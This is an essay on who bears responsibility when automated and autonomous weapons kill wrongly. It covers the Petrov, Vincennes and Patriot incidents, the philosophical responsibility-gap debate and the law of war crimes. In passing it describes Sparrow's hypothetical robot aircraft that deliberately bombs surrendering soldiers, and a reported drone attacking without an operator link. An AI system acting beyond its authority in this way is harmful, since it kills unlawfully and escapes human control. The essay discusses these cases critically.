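| Case | Time for the decision | What could have exposed the error | What waiting risked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrov | About five minutes, by his account | The oddness of a five-missile attack, and later the ground radar | Less time for Soviet leaders to respond |
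| Vincennes | About 3 minutes 40 seconds | The crew's own altitude readouts | An attack from an aircraft too close to stop |
| Tornado | About one minute | A wider air picture, which the battery lacked | A missile hitting the battery |

People often cite Petrov as proof that a human should stay in the loop, and his case is equally good evidence for giving that human time. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so he could call the alarm false and still expect the radar to confirm or contradict him before impact. If he had been at a console in Kuwait, with a missile apparently a minute away and orders to defend his unit, the same even odds that the alarm was real would have been a strong reason to fire.

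The British inquiry into the Tornado shootdown thought that if the battery crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. A short delay might therefore have saved the airmen even if the crew, unlike Petrov, had trusted the software completely.

Extra time did not save Flight 655, though. Rogers had permission to fire at 20 miles but let the aircraft come closer for more than a minute, because the ship had detected none of the electronic signals he would have expected from a fighter. The false reports of a descent began during this delay, and nobody used the time to check the altitude.

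The aircraft's distance limited how long Rogers could wait. Crowe estimated that it was closing at five or six miles a minute, and that Rogers needed to act before it came much nearer than ten miles. It had taken off from a runway 47 miles away, which left about seven minutes in total, and nearly half of that had passed before Rogers knew of a possible threat. Long-range radar should give a crew more time, but it helps less when the ship is close to an airfield. Fogarty noted that naval weapons could reach targets too far away for sensors to evaluate, and could often react faster than sensors could evaluate a target.

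The official remedies differed. Fogarty suggested that the navy look at putting altitude on the large screen, so that officers could see correct machine data without asking for it, and Crowe wanted displays that separated crucial information from the rest. The Defense Science Board wanted Patriot operators to have more oversight and control, because they had relied too much on the machine. Always trusting the machine would have been disastrous in 1983, while always trusting the person would have helped in 2003 only if that person had better information.

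### Why three cases give no error rate

These incidents don't show whether people or machines make more mistakes, because they are famous for being dramatic and people choose them to make a point. An error rate would also have to include the times when nothing went wrong. The US Department of Defense investigation put commercial traffic in the Persian Gulf area at more than 1,000 flights a week, and American crews fired on almost none of them. Nobody has published a matching count of the false alarms that Soviet officers dismissed or the Patriot errors that operators caught. A witness quoted by The Register remembered a technician from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, bursting in and shouting "Don't shoot!" If he prevented an accident, a list of shootdowns would not include it.

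The Patriot figures are the most complete, but even they give very different error rates depending on what is counted. Two aircraft were lost in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000. The Defense Science Board also noted that with about 60 Patriot units, there were millions of occasions when a unit could have observed a friendly aircraft, which makes the rate roughly one in a million. But Patriot units fired at only nine enemy missiles and two friendly aircraft, so almost one in five of their targets was a mistake. The two lower rates describe the danger to any one flight, while the highest is closer to what mattered to a crew about to fire.

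A classifier that correctly recognised 99.9 per cent of those 41,000 friendly flights would still raise 41 false alarms, against nine real missiles. A crew that believed every alarm would be wrong about four times out of five. Training people to trust the software was therefore riskier in Iraq than it would have been under a heavy missile attack.

Patriot's performance in ballistic missile defence also can't be compared with a human baseline, because nobody can do the job without computers. The nine missiles that Patriot engaged caused no damage or deaths among coalition forces. Removing the automation would have removed that protection as well as the risk to friendly aircraft.

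### Who answered

Petrov judged correctly and, by his own account, received a reprimand for not keeping his log up to date. He believed rewarding him would have meant blaming the people responsible for the faulty system.

After the Vincennes shot down the airliner, the crew first reported shooting down an F-14. More than nine hours later, a message from the ship still described the aircraft as descending at 7,800 feet. The data tapes showed this was wrong, which supports Filler's argument that machine logs can be better evidence than memory. But the tapes led to no lasting punishment. Fogarty found that no one in the navy had been negligent or culpable, and judged that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had.

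Crist had administratively censured one officer, whose name is blacked out in the released memorandum, but US Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci had the censure withdrawn. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported that investigators had faulted a commander for not adequately verifying what he told the captain.

American officials also blamed Iran. Fogarty said Iran shared responsibility because it let an airliner fly near a battle, and Crowe held Iran principally responsible. But Fogarty also found that the Vincennes had entered Iranian territorial waters during the gunfight. In ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014), a collection of American diplomats' recollections, one diplomat recalls hearing speculation that the navy had not been prudent enough before shooting, but being unable to say so publicly. Another,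 John Buche, recalls that the government was in "full damage-control mode".

Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice, but the two governments settled in 1996, and no court ruled on whether the attack had been lawful. The United States did not admit liability but agreed to pay the families of the Iranians killed $62 million, a figure given in Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History*.

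The inquiries into the Tornado shootdown also found no one to punish. According to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), CENTCOM concluded that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed existing procedures, and its investigators found no negligence. Ivor Caplin (2004), a junior British defence minister, told Parliament that there was no single cause. The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors. Several came from decisions made far from the battery, such as how broadly to define an anti-radiation missile and which routes aircraft should fly home. The crew had done what the army trained them to do, so punishing them would have been hard to justify. The published British summary does not name anyone who made those earlier decisions.

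## The responsibility gap argument and its critics, from 2004

The inquiries into the Tornado shootdown found nobody to punish, but people had written the rules that made Patriot mistake a descending aircraft for a missile. A machine that learns from data follows patterns that nobody wrote down. Since 2004, philosophers have argued over whether such a machine could cause a wrongful death for which no person can fairly be blamed, which they call a responsibility gap. A responsibility gap differs from the accountability gap at Hawija, where the military could have blamed someone and did not.

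### Matthias and machines that learn

The term "responsibility gap" comes from Matthias (2004), *The responsibility gap*, which the philosopher John Danaher called "an obscure article in an obscure journal", according to The Irish Times (2023). Andreas Matthias, a philosopher and former programmer, started from the premise that people are responsible for an act only if they know the particular facts surrounding it and can freely choose between alternatives in light of those facts.

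Under this condition, someone is usually responsible for what an ordinary machine does. The operating manual specifies what the machine will do, which transfers control from the maker to the user. People who burn down their house with a candle are responsible because everyone knows what candles do. But if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible because no user could expect that.

A learning machine upsets this arrangement because its behaviour changes after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually reach their minimum, but it can't predict what the lift will do on a given afternoon, and the building's owner knows even less than the manufacturer.

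Matthias describes programmers gradually losing control. Someone who writes every instruction can find and correct each error. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights, which nobody can read as rules, so people must infer what it knows by testing it. In reinforcement learning, a system improves by trial and error, often in the environment where it operates, which makes some errors unavoidable. An autonomous agent may also act where its maker cannot see it, and his examples include missile targeting systems. Human supervision often can't restore control, because the machine has more information than the supervisor or works too fast.

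Matthias concludes that some harms will have no responsible person. Society could avoid this by giving up learning machines, but he thinks that unrealistic.

In a footnote, Matthias rejects the obvious reply that makers and users at least know how often the machine fails. He says that even if 97 per cent of lifts work almost perfectly, this is no guarantee against an error. Much of the later dispute is about whether responsibility requires knowing that a particular lift will fail today, or only that such lifts sometimes fail. The first standard would leave hardly anyone who takes a risk responsible for the result, while the second could make both the maker and the owner responsible.

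The argument applies best to machines that keep learning in use. An army can prevent surprises from further learning by freezing a weapon's software after testing, but this doesn't make the software understandable. Wood and Rebera (2026) explain in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that large trained models have too many connections for anyone to inspect. Even an expert may be unable to tell which parts of a model's behaviour came from human instructions and which from the data.

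Matthias later emphasised a different problem: people who escape the consequences of what they do, which can happen whether or not a learning machine is involved. He told The Irish Times that closing the gap meant tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule".

### Sparrow's argument about weapons

In *Killer Robots*, Robert Sparrow (2007) applies the responsibility gap argument to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has made no targeting error and knows that the soldiers want to surrender. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or it may want revenge for other robots. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge.

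Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He argues that killing people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault, but objects to weapons that would typically leave nobody responsible.

Sparrow then considers who might be responsible for the bombing. The programmers would be if they had been negligent. But if they warned the military that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, whoever sends it into battle takes on the responsibility. And if the machine learns from experience, it can make choices that the programmers neither predicted nor controlled. Sparrow compares the programmers to parents whose children have left home. This argument assumes that makers who took due care are not responsible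 for what they could not predict or control.

The commanding officer is harder to excuse. An officer who fires long-range artillery accepts that some shells will miss, and is responsible for the people they kill. Sparrow concedes that the same rule could apply to autonomous weapons if they were merely unpredictable. He excuses the officer on the grounds that the machine chooses its own targets, so the officer's orders influence its actions without determining them. This argument depends on the machine making a real choice, and Sparrow admits that what he means by choice "must remain somewhat mysterious".

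Sparrow also excludes the machine, because he argues that responsibility requires the possibility of punishment, and punishment requires suffering. An army could destroy a robot or cut off its power, but he thinks neither would punish it unless it could suffer in a way that moved people to sympathy. If engineers built such a robot, armies would have to care about its death as they do about a soldier's, and one of the main reasons for using robots would disappear.

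Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make decisions their commanders don't control but are too young to be fully responsible for them. He thinks it would be unfair to the commander to hold them responsible for what the machine does, and unfair to the victims to hold nobody responsible, so he concludes that using the weapon is wrong either way.

The argument is mainly about future machines, since Sparrow accepted that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were still comparable to artillery. But he did not think keeping a human in the loop would resolve who is responsible. If software identifies aircraft as friend or foe and the pilot relies on it to fire, it is still unclear who is responsible for the identification. He also expected the pace of combat to push people out of the decision.

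### Taking a known risk

Most critics attack the step that excuses the commander. Wood and Rebera deny that machines decide or choose anything, and say they only execute processes as people built or programmed them to. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a reply in the journal that published Sparrow's article, also rejects the idea that autonomous weapons are wrong in principle. If the critics are right, the aircraft that bombed the surrendering soldiers was an unpredictable weapon, and Sparrow's rule for artillery applies to the officer who launched it.

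Other critics argue that a commander can be responsible even without control. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) gives the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver could not control the car at that moment but knew of the risk and chose to drive. Similarly, a commander who launches an autonomous weapon cannot know which civilian it might kill, but knows, or ought to know, that it might kill civilians.

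Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use Sparrow's example of child soldiers against him. They say that Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa, is plainly responsible for the killings those children carried out. Anyone who gives a weapon to someone not competent to use it is at best negligent, and is responsible for the result. In their view, the same is true of an officer who releases a nearly competent robot.

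The philosopher Deane Baker compares an autonomous weapon to a dog. *What is meant by "an accountability gap"?*, a training page developed with Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, uses his comparison to teach defence staff about responsibility. If a military dog attacks the wrong person, its handler is accountable, even if nobody expected the attack. The trainer or breeder may share the blame. The army might kill the dog to protect others, but that would not be a punishment. The comparison also suggests that a commander can restrict a weapon to a particular area, much as a handler can keep a dog on a short lead or inside a walled yard.

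Baker's comparison shows that an army can make someone answerable for a creature it cannot fully control. But a handler who trained the dog well and kept it on a lead may have to accept the consequences of an attack without deserving blame for it. Sparrow never denied that an army could impose such a rule on commanders, but he thought it would be unfair. The reply to him has to be that commanders know the rule and the risk before they launch.

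That reply depends on what the commander could foresee. People have lived with dogs for thousands of years and know roughly how they go wrong. Wood and Rebera warn that users of an opaque weapon may not know what kinds of mistake it could make, and so cannot set limits to prevent them. They think commanders with good character, trained judgement and a minimum of technical knowledge could still use such a weapon responsibly. But judgement can't supply information that nobody has, and *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* accepts that there may be a responsibility gap when the consequences are unforeseeable.

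This leaves a much smaller gap than the one Sparrow described. A commander who uses a barely tested weapon near civilians is reckless, even if the particular failure was a surprise. The only case in which nobody would be to blame is one where a properly tested weapon, used within its limits, failed in a way that no one had reason to expect.

Even when the commander is responsible, it is for taking the risk. Many people would think that taking a bad risk is less serious than Sparrow's example, the deliberate killing of soldiers who were trying to surrender. This difference also matters for criminal liability, which usually depends on what the accused knew or intended.

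### Setting a tolerable failure rate

Simpson and Müller borrow another answer from engineering. Suppose a bridge collapses. If it was marked for five tonnes and someone drove a seven-tonne lorry over it, the driver is responsible. If the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is responsible, and probably the inspector too. But if the river rose to a level expected once in 300 years, perhaps nobody did anything wrong. The engineers could have built a stronger bridge, but the money was better spent elsewhere.

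Simpson and Müller use "tolerance level" to mean the conditions a bridge has to withstand and how reliably it must withstand them. Public authorities set this level by weighing the cost of a safer design against the harm from a failure, and by considering who bears the risk. For some products, the standard makes sense only across many uses. If regulators accept that one in 1,000 people who take an anti-malarial drug will hallucinate, one patient's hallucinations can't show whether the drug meets that standard.

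A state could treat an autonomous weapon in the same way. It would set a limit on how often the weapon may attack the wrong target, test the weapon against that limit and license it for particular conditions. If the weapon then killed a civilian, investigators would ask whether the regulator was responsible for setting the limit too high, the manufacturer for failing to meet it or the commander for ignoring the conditions.

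Simpson and Müller accept that sometimes no one would be to blame, a "blameworthiness gap" like the one after the flood, but they deny that this makes the weapon impermissible. In their view, the moral question is whether the weapon distributes risk fairly. They argue that some autonomous weapons could do so, and that governments have a duty to regulate their design and manufacture.

This answers Matthias's footnote. A commander can't use a failure rate to predict what will happen in the next attack, but the rate can show whether people took an acceptable risk. Societies already rely on such rates for medicines and bridges.

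Weapons are harder to certify. Suppose the limit is one wrong target in 1,000 attacks. A weapon that exactly meets this limit has almost a 10 per cent chance of hitting at least one wrong target in its first 100 attacks, so an early mistake is weak evidence that the weapon exceeds the limit. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is no higher than the limit, testers would need about 3,000 independent trials without an error. Those trials would also have to resemble the war in which the army uses the weapon. Patriot's classification rules suited the heavy missile attack its designers expected, but failed when there were many friendly aircraft in the sky.

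The bridge also differs from the weapon in who benefits. Drivers accept some risk in return for using the bridge, but a family in a village under attack gets no benefit from a weapon that protects the other side's soldiers, and has no say in how much risk is allowed. Simpson and Müller take this seriously, which is why they put so much weight on fairness. The most natural standard would be that the weapon must not expose civilians to more risk than human forces would, but there is no reliable human error rate on which to base that limit.

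### Shared responsibility and the wish to punish

A further reply is that Sparrow was wrong to look for a single culprit. When the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 and nearly 200 people died, a crew member had gone to sleep and left the bow doors open, nobody had checked them and the ship was unstable. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* uses the disaster, for which several people were responsible, to illustrate the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a harm that it is hard to work out each person's share of the responsibility.

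When an autonomous weapon carries out a wrongful strike, designers, testers, commanders and ministers may often each have done something wrong. But people who share responsibility can easily pass it on. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a report on drone swarms, describes how a designer can claim to have built only an early framework, the quality assurance team can point out that the system met its requirements, and the operator can blame the system. The planners of the Hawija strike could make similar excuses, although it involved no learning machine.

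Longo recommends writing down in advance what each role answers for. Interface engineers, for example, would be responsible for showing uncertainty faithfully, and mission commanders for the acceptable level of risk. Without such a list, he expects the blame to fall on the operator nearest the machine, who becomes what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". The operator protects the wider organisation by taking the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects passengers by taking the force of a crash.

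Even a fair division of responsibility might not satisfy the public. John Danaher argued in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) that people who see a serious wrong want to punish someone who deserves it. As robots cause more harm, there may be no such person, because the machine can't deserve punishment and the people behind it may have done nothing bad enough to deserve it. Compensation and better software would not satisfy the desire to punish. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) cites Danaher's worry that people may then look for a scapegoat.

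Danaher's point is about what people want, which doesn't settle what anyone deserves. It matters in war because a public that feels cheated may stop trusting the institutions that investigate killings. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* treats a gap as less serious. Programmers can sometimes prevent a repeat of the error without punishing anyone, and a funeral can honour the dead even if nobody is to blame. Both points are true, but the relatives still don't get what Sparrow said they were owed, an explanation from someone who accepts responsibility.

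### Four gaps instead of one

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci think the debate has mixed up several kinds of responsibility. Matthias and Sparrow wrote mainly about blame, but a person can owe an explanation without being to blame, and a duty to prevent harm applies before anything goes wrong. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore distinguish four responsibility gaps. The military examples in this table are illustrations.

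| Gap | What is missing | Example in a targeting staff |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person whom others can fairly blame for the harm | Everyone took due care, and the weapon failed in a way nobody could foresee |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their own decisions to others | An officer approved a target but can't say why the software ranked it first |
| Public accountability | An explanation from public bodies to citizens | A ministry can't tell parliament how a private company's model picks out targets |
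| Active responsibility | People who are aware of their duty to prevent harm, and able and motivated to fulfil it | Engineers improve the software's speed and assume that someone else is checking for harm to civilians |

The distinction clarifies what the replies to Sparrow achieve. Holding the commander responsible for the risk narrows the culpability gap, but the commander may still be unable to explain why the weapon attacked a particular bus. Software that explains its outputs might help, but it won't motivate anyone to check them.

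Santoni de Sio and Mecacci say that AI did not create the culpability gap, because large bureaucracies and companies already produced it. In their view, AI adds opacity and more people to the chain, which gives each person a better excuse. They argue that Simpson and Müller underestimate how much AI changes this, and that Matthias and Sparrow wrongly treat one gap as the whole problem and as impossible to solve.

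Their own remedy is a demanding form of meaningful human control with two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking means that the system's behaviour responds to the relevant facts and to the moral reasons of the people in charge. Tracing means that at least one person involved in its design or use understands what it can do and accepts responsibility for it. An operator who approves every attack without understanding the software would fail the tracing condition despite being in the loop. These conditions describe a well-designed system, which a military would still have to be willing to adopt.

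### Accepting responsibility in advance

Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard proposed in 2022 that the designers, developers and users of an autonomous weapon accept moral responsibility for its effects before it is used. They call this a "moral gambit". These people know that the weapon may do something nobody predicted, and if they go ahead, they accept responsibility for the unpredicted effects as well as the intended ones. They do so as individuals, so none of them can later say that the organisation was responsible.

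Taddeo and Blanchard would support the gambit with institutional safeguards. The people involved would need a system they can interpret and a realistic assessment of how predictable it is, and they would weigh the risks and benefits before each use. Auditors would examine the weapon and how the military bought and deployed it, and a set process would identify mistakes and provide redress. Taddeo and Blanchard limit the proposal to non-lethal uses, so it does not cover Sparrow's example of a weapon that bombs surrendering soldiers.

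One difficulty with the gambit is that accepting responsibility isn't the same as deserving blame. Someone who guarantees a friend's loan has to pay if the friend defaults, but has done nothing wrong. The gambit avoids some of the unfairness Sparrow identified, because the officer has agreed to the terms, though it is less clear that a junior officer could refuse them.

The main practical objection is that militaries have little reason to enforce the promise. Amnesty International found in 2014 that American military justice relied heavily on soldiers' own accounts, and that commanders decided whether a case went to trial, even when an investigation might call their own conduct into question. Two senior commanders advised the Pentagon not to punish anyone for the Kabul strike, even though it had drawn worldwide attention. An officer whose non-lethal robot had injured a bystander would be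 even less likely to be punished.

Real penalties might create the opposite problem by making officers too cautious. Critics of the US drug regulator argue that its officials are too cautious because they get blamed for approving a dangerous drug but rarely for delaying a useful one. Similarly, an officer held personally responsible for everything unexpected an autonomous weapon did might refuse to use it even when it was safer for civilians. Taddeo and Blanchard's proposal would therefore need investigators from outside the chain of command who would consider what would probably have happened without the machine.

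### Arkin's case for the machine

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, centred his argument on that comparison. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he proposed that machines might eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, though not perfectly. According to Simpson and Müller, Arkin thinks autonomous weapons are justified if fewer people die than would if humans did the fighting. Sparrow's argument isn't a direct reply to this, because it would apply even to a weapon that saved lives.

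Arkin's reasons were that a robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it is sure of the target, and that it feels no fear, anger or wish for revenge. It could also combine information from more sensors than a person can follow, and report abuses by the soldiers around it. He cited the Vincennes, and thought a machine could avoid that kind of scenario fulfilment.

His evidence on soldiers came largely from a survey that an American army mental health team carried out in Iraq in 2006. The team collected anonymous answers from 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines.

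| Survey answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| All non-combatants should be treated as insurgents | 17% | 17% |
| Would report a unit member for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 55% | 40% |
| Would report a unit member for unnecessarily damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

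About one in ten troops admitted to mistreating non-combatants by unnecessarily hitting or kicking them or damaging their property. Well over a third would allow torture to save a comrade's life. Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to report mistreating civilians as those with low levels, which supports Arkin's view that emotion contributes to abuse.

These answers are alarming, but they are self-reported attitudes and conduct from one war, and they don't measure the rate of unlawful killing. The survey is also most relevant to troops who meet civilians face to face. It is of little use for understanding the crews and analysts in the Pentagon's casualty files, who mostly killed people by misjudging what they saw. A machine without anger might not have fired at My Lai, but it could still have mistaken the hospital at Kunduz for the building nearby.

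Emotions can also protect people. At My Lai, the helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between American troops and a group of villagers, and helped fly some of them out. Arkin's robot might refuse an unlawful order because of a rule, but only if its programmers had foreseen the situation. The lawyer Kevin Jon Heller later made a broader argument based on human psychology.

Arkin also designed software to make a robot obey the rules. He called it an "ethical governor", after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. It sits between the part of the robot that proposes an attack and the weapon that carries it out, and blocks the attack unless it passes a series of checks.

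The governor first gathers evidence about the target, its location and its surroundings. It checks this evidence against a list of prohibitions from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and a single violation blocks the attack. At least one order must also require force against that target, so the robot holds its fire by default. Finally, the governor looks for an available weapon and a way of firing it that would achieve the military aim without excessive harm to civilians. If it finds none, the robot doesn't fire.

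Arkin added a "responsibility advisor", which would require a named operator to accept responsibility before a mission and again before overriding the governor. This requirement resembles Taddeo and Blanchard's gambit, although Arkin applied it to lethal weapons.

His team tested the governor in computer simulations. In one, a drone found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack because the site was protected. This showed that software can apply a rule once it has the right facts. But the simulation supplied those facts, including who the fighters were and where they were, so it did not test whether a machine could tell fighters from mourners or recognise that a wounded man was trying to surrender.

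Machine vision has improved greatly since 2009, but nobody has published a field trial showing that an autonomous weapon follows the laws of war better than soldiers in the same conditions. There is also little evidence from combat. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* cites a United Nations report that a Kargu-2 drone may have hunted down and attacked retreating soldiers in Libya without a data link to its operator. Even if it did, the incident would show only that such a weapon can attack by itself.

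Wood and Rebera doubt that better recognition would be enough. A system might correctly identify an enemy combatant, whom the law allows soldiers to kill, and still miss a reason to spare him. They argue that no training data could cover every such reason. Future tests might disprove that claim, and Arkin's hope that machines will outperform soldiers is also untested in the field.

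## Who could be punished or made to pay: the legal debate from 2012

Arkin wanted a named operator to accept responsibility before each mission, but a court could not convict the operator of a war crime on that basis alone. Prosecutors would have to prove the operator's actions and state of mind. Human Rights Watch, in *Mind the Gap* (2015), considered everyone who might be held responsible for an autonomous weapon's unlawful attack and concluded that most of them would probably escape liability. The organisation, which had campaigned for a ban on such weapons since 2012, presented this accountability gap as a further reason for one.

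Bo wrote in 2025 that no war crimes prosecution had involved an autonomous weapon or any other AI-enabled targeting system. Lawyers therefore have to predict what a court would do, and a hypothetical case helps show what prosecutors might be unable to prove.

Suppose an army lieutenant, on a colonel's orders, launches a munition that circles over a district for 40 minutes, looks for armoured vehicles and attacks any it finds, without further human approval. Its software misidentifies a bus as a troop carrier, and the munition destroys the bus and kills 23 passengers. Nobody in the army wanted to kill them or knew the bus was there.

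### The lieutenant's state of mind

Investigators would probably start with the lieutenant, because she launched the munition. A crime consists of an act and a state of mind (mens rea). The passengers would be alive if she hadn't launched, but the lawyer Paola Gaeta, whose work Bo cites, thinks it unclear whether an attack caused by an AI system's failure counts as the user's own act.

Her state of mind is the bigger obstacle. The war crime of attacking civilians consists of intentionally directing an attack against them. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), normally requires both intent and knowledge. People intend a result if they mean to cause it or know that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. Bo thinks war crimes of this kind require direct intent and cites a 2008 ICC decision.

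| What the lieutenant thought when she launched | Legal term | Enough for the war crime of attacking civilians? |
|---|---|---|
| She wanted the munition to hit a bus | Direct intent | Yes |
| She had another aim but was certain it would hit a bus | Knowledge | Disputed: it meets the Rome Statute's general rule but may fall short of direct intent |
| She saw a real risk to buses and accepted it | Recklessness, or dolus eventualis | Disputed: the Yugoslavia tribunal accepted recklessness, but the ICC probably would not |
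| She never thought about buses, though a careful officer would have | Negligence | Generally no |
| She was sure that it would attack only armoured vehicles | Honest mistake | No |

An honest mistake is not a crime because it rules out intent. A soldier who fires at a bus in the sincere belief that it is a tank did not mean to attack civilians. He may have been careless and failed to take the precautions that the law requires, but that failure is not in itself a war crime. A 2016 post on the ICRC's law and policy blog gives the example of someone who shoots down an airliner. He attacked civilians if he knew that it was probably a civilian aircraft, but if he was sure that it was a military one, the only question is whether he took enough precautions.

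Unlike that soldier, the lieutenant had no belief about the bus. She had a belief only about the munition, so her guilt depends on whether accepting a risk is criminal.

### Accepting a foreseen risk

Many legal systems recognise dolus eventualis, the state of mind of someone who foresees a harm as likely, accepts it and goes ahead. It is close to recklessness, but lawyers treat it as a form of intent. The treaty rules that preceded the Rome Statute punish people who "wilfully" attack civilians, and the ICRC's official commentary says this includes accepting the possibility of a result without being certain of it. The Rome Statute's wording is stricter and seems to exclude dolus eventualis, so one court might convict an officer whom another would acquit.

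The difference would matter in a routine launch. Suppose that in trials the munition's software mistook 2 in every 100 buses for troop carriers. The lieutenant knows this, and knows that about five buses will pass below during the flight. The munition has a nearly 10 per cent chance of attacking at least one. That is a terrible risk to take with a busload of people, but an attack with those odds is far from one that will occur in the ordinary course of events.

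The ICRC blog post defends the stricter rule with the example of an active protection system, which some armies fit to vehicles. Once the crew switches it on, it detects incoming rocket-propelled grenades and destroys them with a shotgun-like blast, without human approval. If it malfunctions and fires into a crowd, the officer who switched it on clearly caused the deaths. But most officers don't know the algorithm well enough to foresee when it will misfire, and the post argues that courts should not pretend that they do. It contrasts this with a landmine, because anyone who lays one near a village knows that it will probably hurt someone sooner or later.

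He also asks why using a machine should make an officer guiltier. If a generally reliable soldier shoots a civilian, few people would convict the officer in charge as if he had fired the shot himself, and the machine may fail less often than the soldier. This is a good argument for an officer who had no warning, but a weaker one for the lieutenant, who has seen the trial results. An officer who knew that one of his soldiers fired on one bus in 50, and still posted him beside a bus route, would be seriously at fault.

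If the army launches 50 of these munitions in similar conditions, the chance that at least one will attack a bus rises above 99 per cent. A prosecutor could argue that the colonel who approved all 50 knew a bus would be attacked, even though each lieutenant could say that her own launch would probably be safe. But this argument may be too broad, because it would also apply to any army that fires enough shells to know that some will go astray.

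Another possible remedy is to make negligence a war crime, much as many countries punish negligent homicide. The ICRC post lists this as one of two ways to deal with the gap, along with relying on state responsibility. Crootof (2015), in *War Torts*, objected that such fixes threaten the legal system they are meant to help. Fatal accidents are common in war, and she feared that a negligence standard would make every commander a war criminal. Prosecutors would then have to ignore most cases or choose among them for political reasons. It would also be hard to justify treating a careless launch of an autonomous munition as a crime, but not an equally careless artillery strike.

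### Judging the decision to launch

Human Rights Watch accepts that a person who deploys an autonomous weapon in order to kill civilians is guilty. In other cases, it thinks an officer would usually escape liability, because the weapon might attack civilians on its own in ways the officer couldn't foresee. The counterargument is that a court can judge the decision to launch on what the officer knew at the time about the weapon, the district and the people in it, even if the officer didn't foresee the particular attack.

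This works well in clear cases. If the lieutenant knew that the munition could not tell buses from troop carriers and launched it over a city at rush hour, a court that accepts recklessness could convict her without understanding the software. If she launched it over a desert where scouts had seen only tanks, hitting the bus was probably an accident. Bo expects courts to move from asking what the accused intended to asking whether the risk was foreseeable and understandable.

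But with a modern weapon, it can easily happen that no one person knows enough. The test engineer may know that the software confuses buses with troop carriers at dusk, while the lieutenant may know that workers in the district take the bus home at that hour. If neither tells the other, neither sees the full risk. A criminal court can't convict one person based on the combined knowledge of two, so the reply to Human Rights Watch depends on whether the army gives test results to the people who launch the weapon.

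Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) separates causing an attack from being legally responsible for it. Even if a commander or programmer contributed to an attack, a prosecutor must still prove that the person acted with intent, knowledge or recklessness. An army that withheld test results would make this harder to prove against its own officers.

### The colonel and a subordinate that cannot commit a crime

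The colonel could be guilty of ordering a crime if he deliberately sent the munition after buses. Otherwise, prosecutors might rely on command responsibility. They would have to prove that he had effective control over a subordinate, that he knew or had reason to know of the subordinate's crime, and that he failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish it.

Command responsibility can't apply if the munition is the subordinate, because the doctrine requires a crime by the subordinate. A machine has no mens rea, so it can't commit one. The colonel also can't punish the munition. Human Rights Watch adds that he may be unable to prevent the attack, because the munition can lose contact with its base or act faster than he can react.

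Even if a court overlooked all this, it would have to decide what the colonel knew. Under the case law that Human Rights Watch cites, a commander has reason to know of a crime once he receives information alarming enough to justify further inquiry. General knowledge that things can go wrong isn't enough. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) cites the Yugoslavia tribunal's judgment on the Croatian general Tihomir Blaškić, in which the appeal judges refused to equate "had reason to know" with "should have known". They held that knowing of any kind of risk, however low, does not suffice. The Rome Statute is broader and also covers military commanders who should have known. The colonel's ignorance would therefore protect him less at the ICC, but the underlying crime would still be missing.

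Human Rights Watch worries that an autonomous weapon could kill civilians several times before anyone had enough warning to have a duty to stop it. A soldier who kills civilians can go to prison for the first killing, even if his commander had no reason to expect it. The group also asks whether one weapon's error would put a commander on notice about others of the same model.

An unlawful strike by one autonomous weapon should probably put a commander on notice about every weapon running the same software. Identical copies of a program usually share the same faults, whereas one soldier's crime may reveal little about the rest of his platoon. If a munition wrongly struck a bus, the colonel in charge would have good reason to ground all munitions with that software until someone found the cause. His legal position would be far worse if he launched another the next day.

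Gerald Mako, in an article for the Lieber Institute, says that command responsibility fails for autonomous weapons, but he also recommends it as a key remedy. He argues that commanders could be liable for deploying a weapon with foreseeable and serious defects in its targeting. These claims are easier to reconcile if commanders answer for their own decision to deploy the weapon. The lawyer Marco Sassòli argued in 2014 that this would be closer to direct responsibility than to command responsibility. Prosecutors would then treat the machine as a weapon rather than a subordinate, and would not need to show that it committed a crime.

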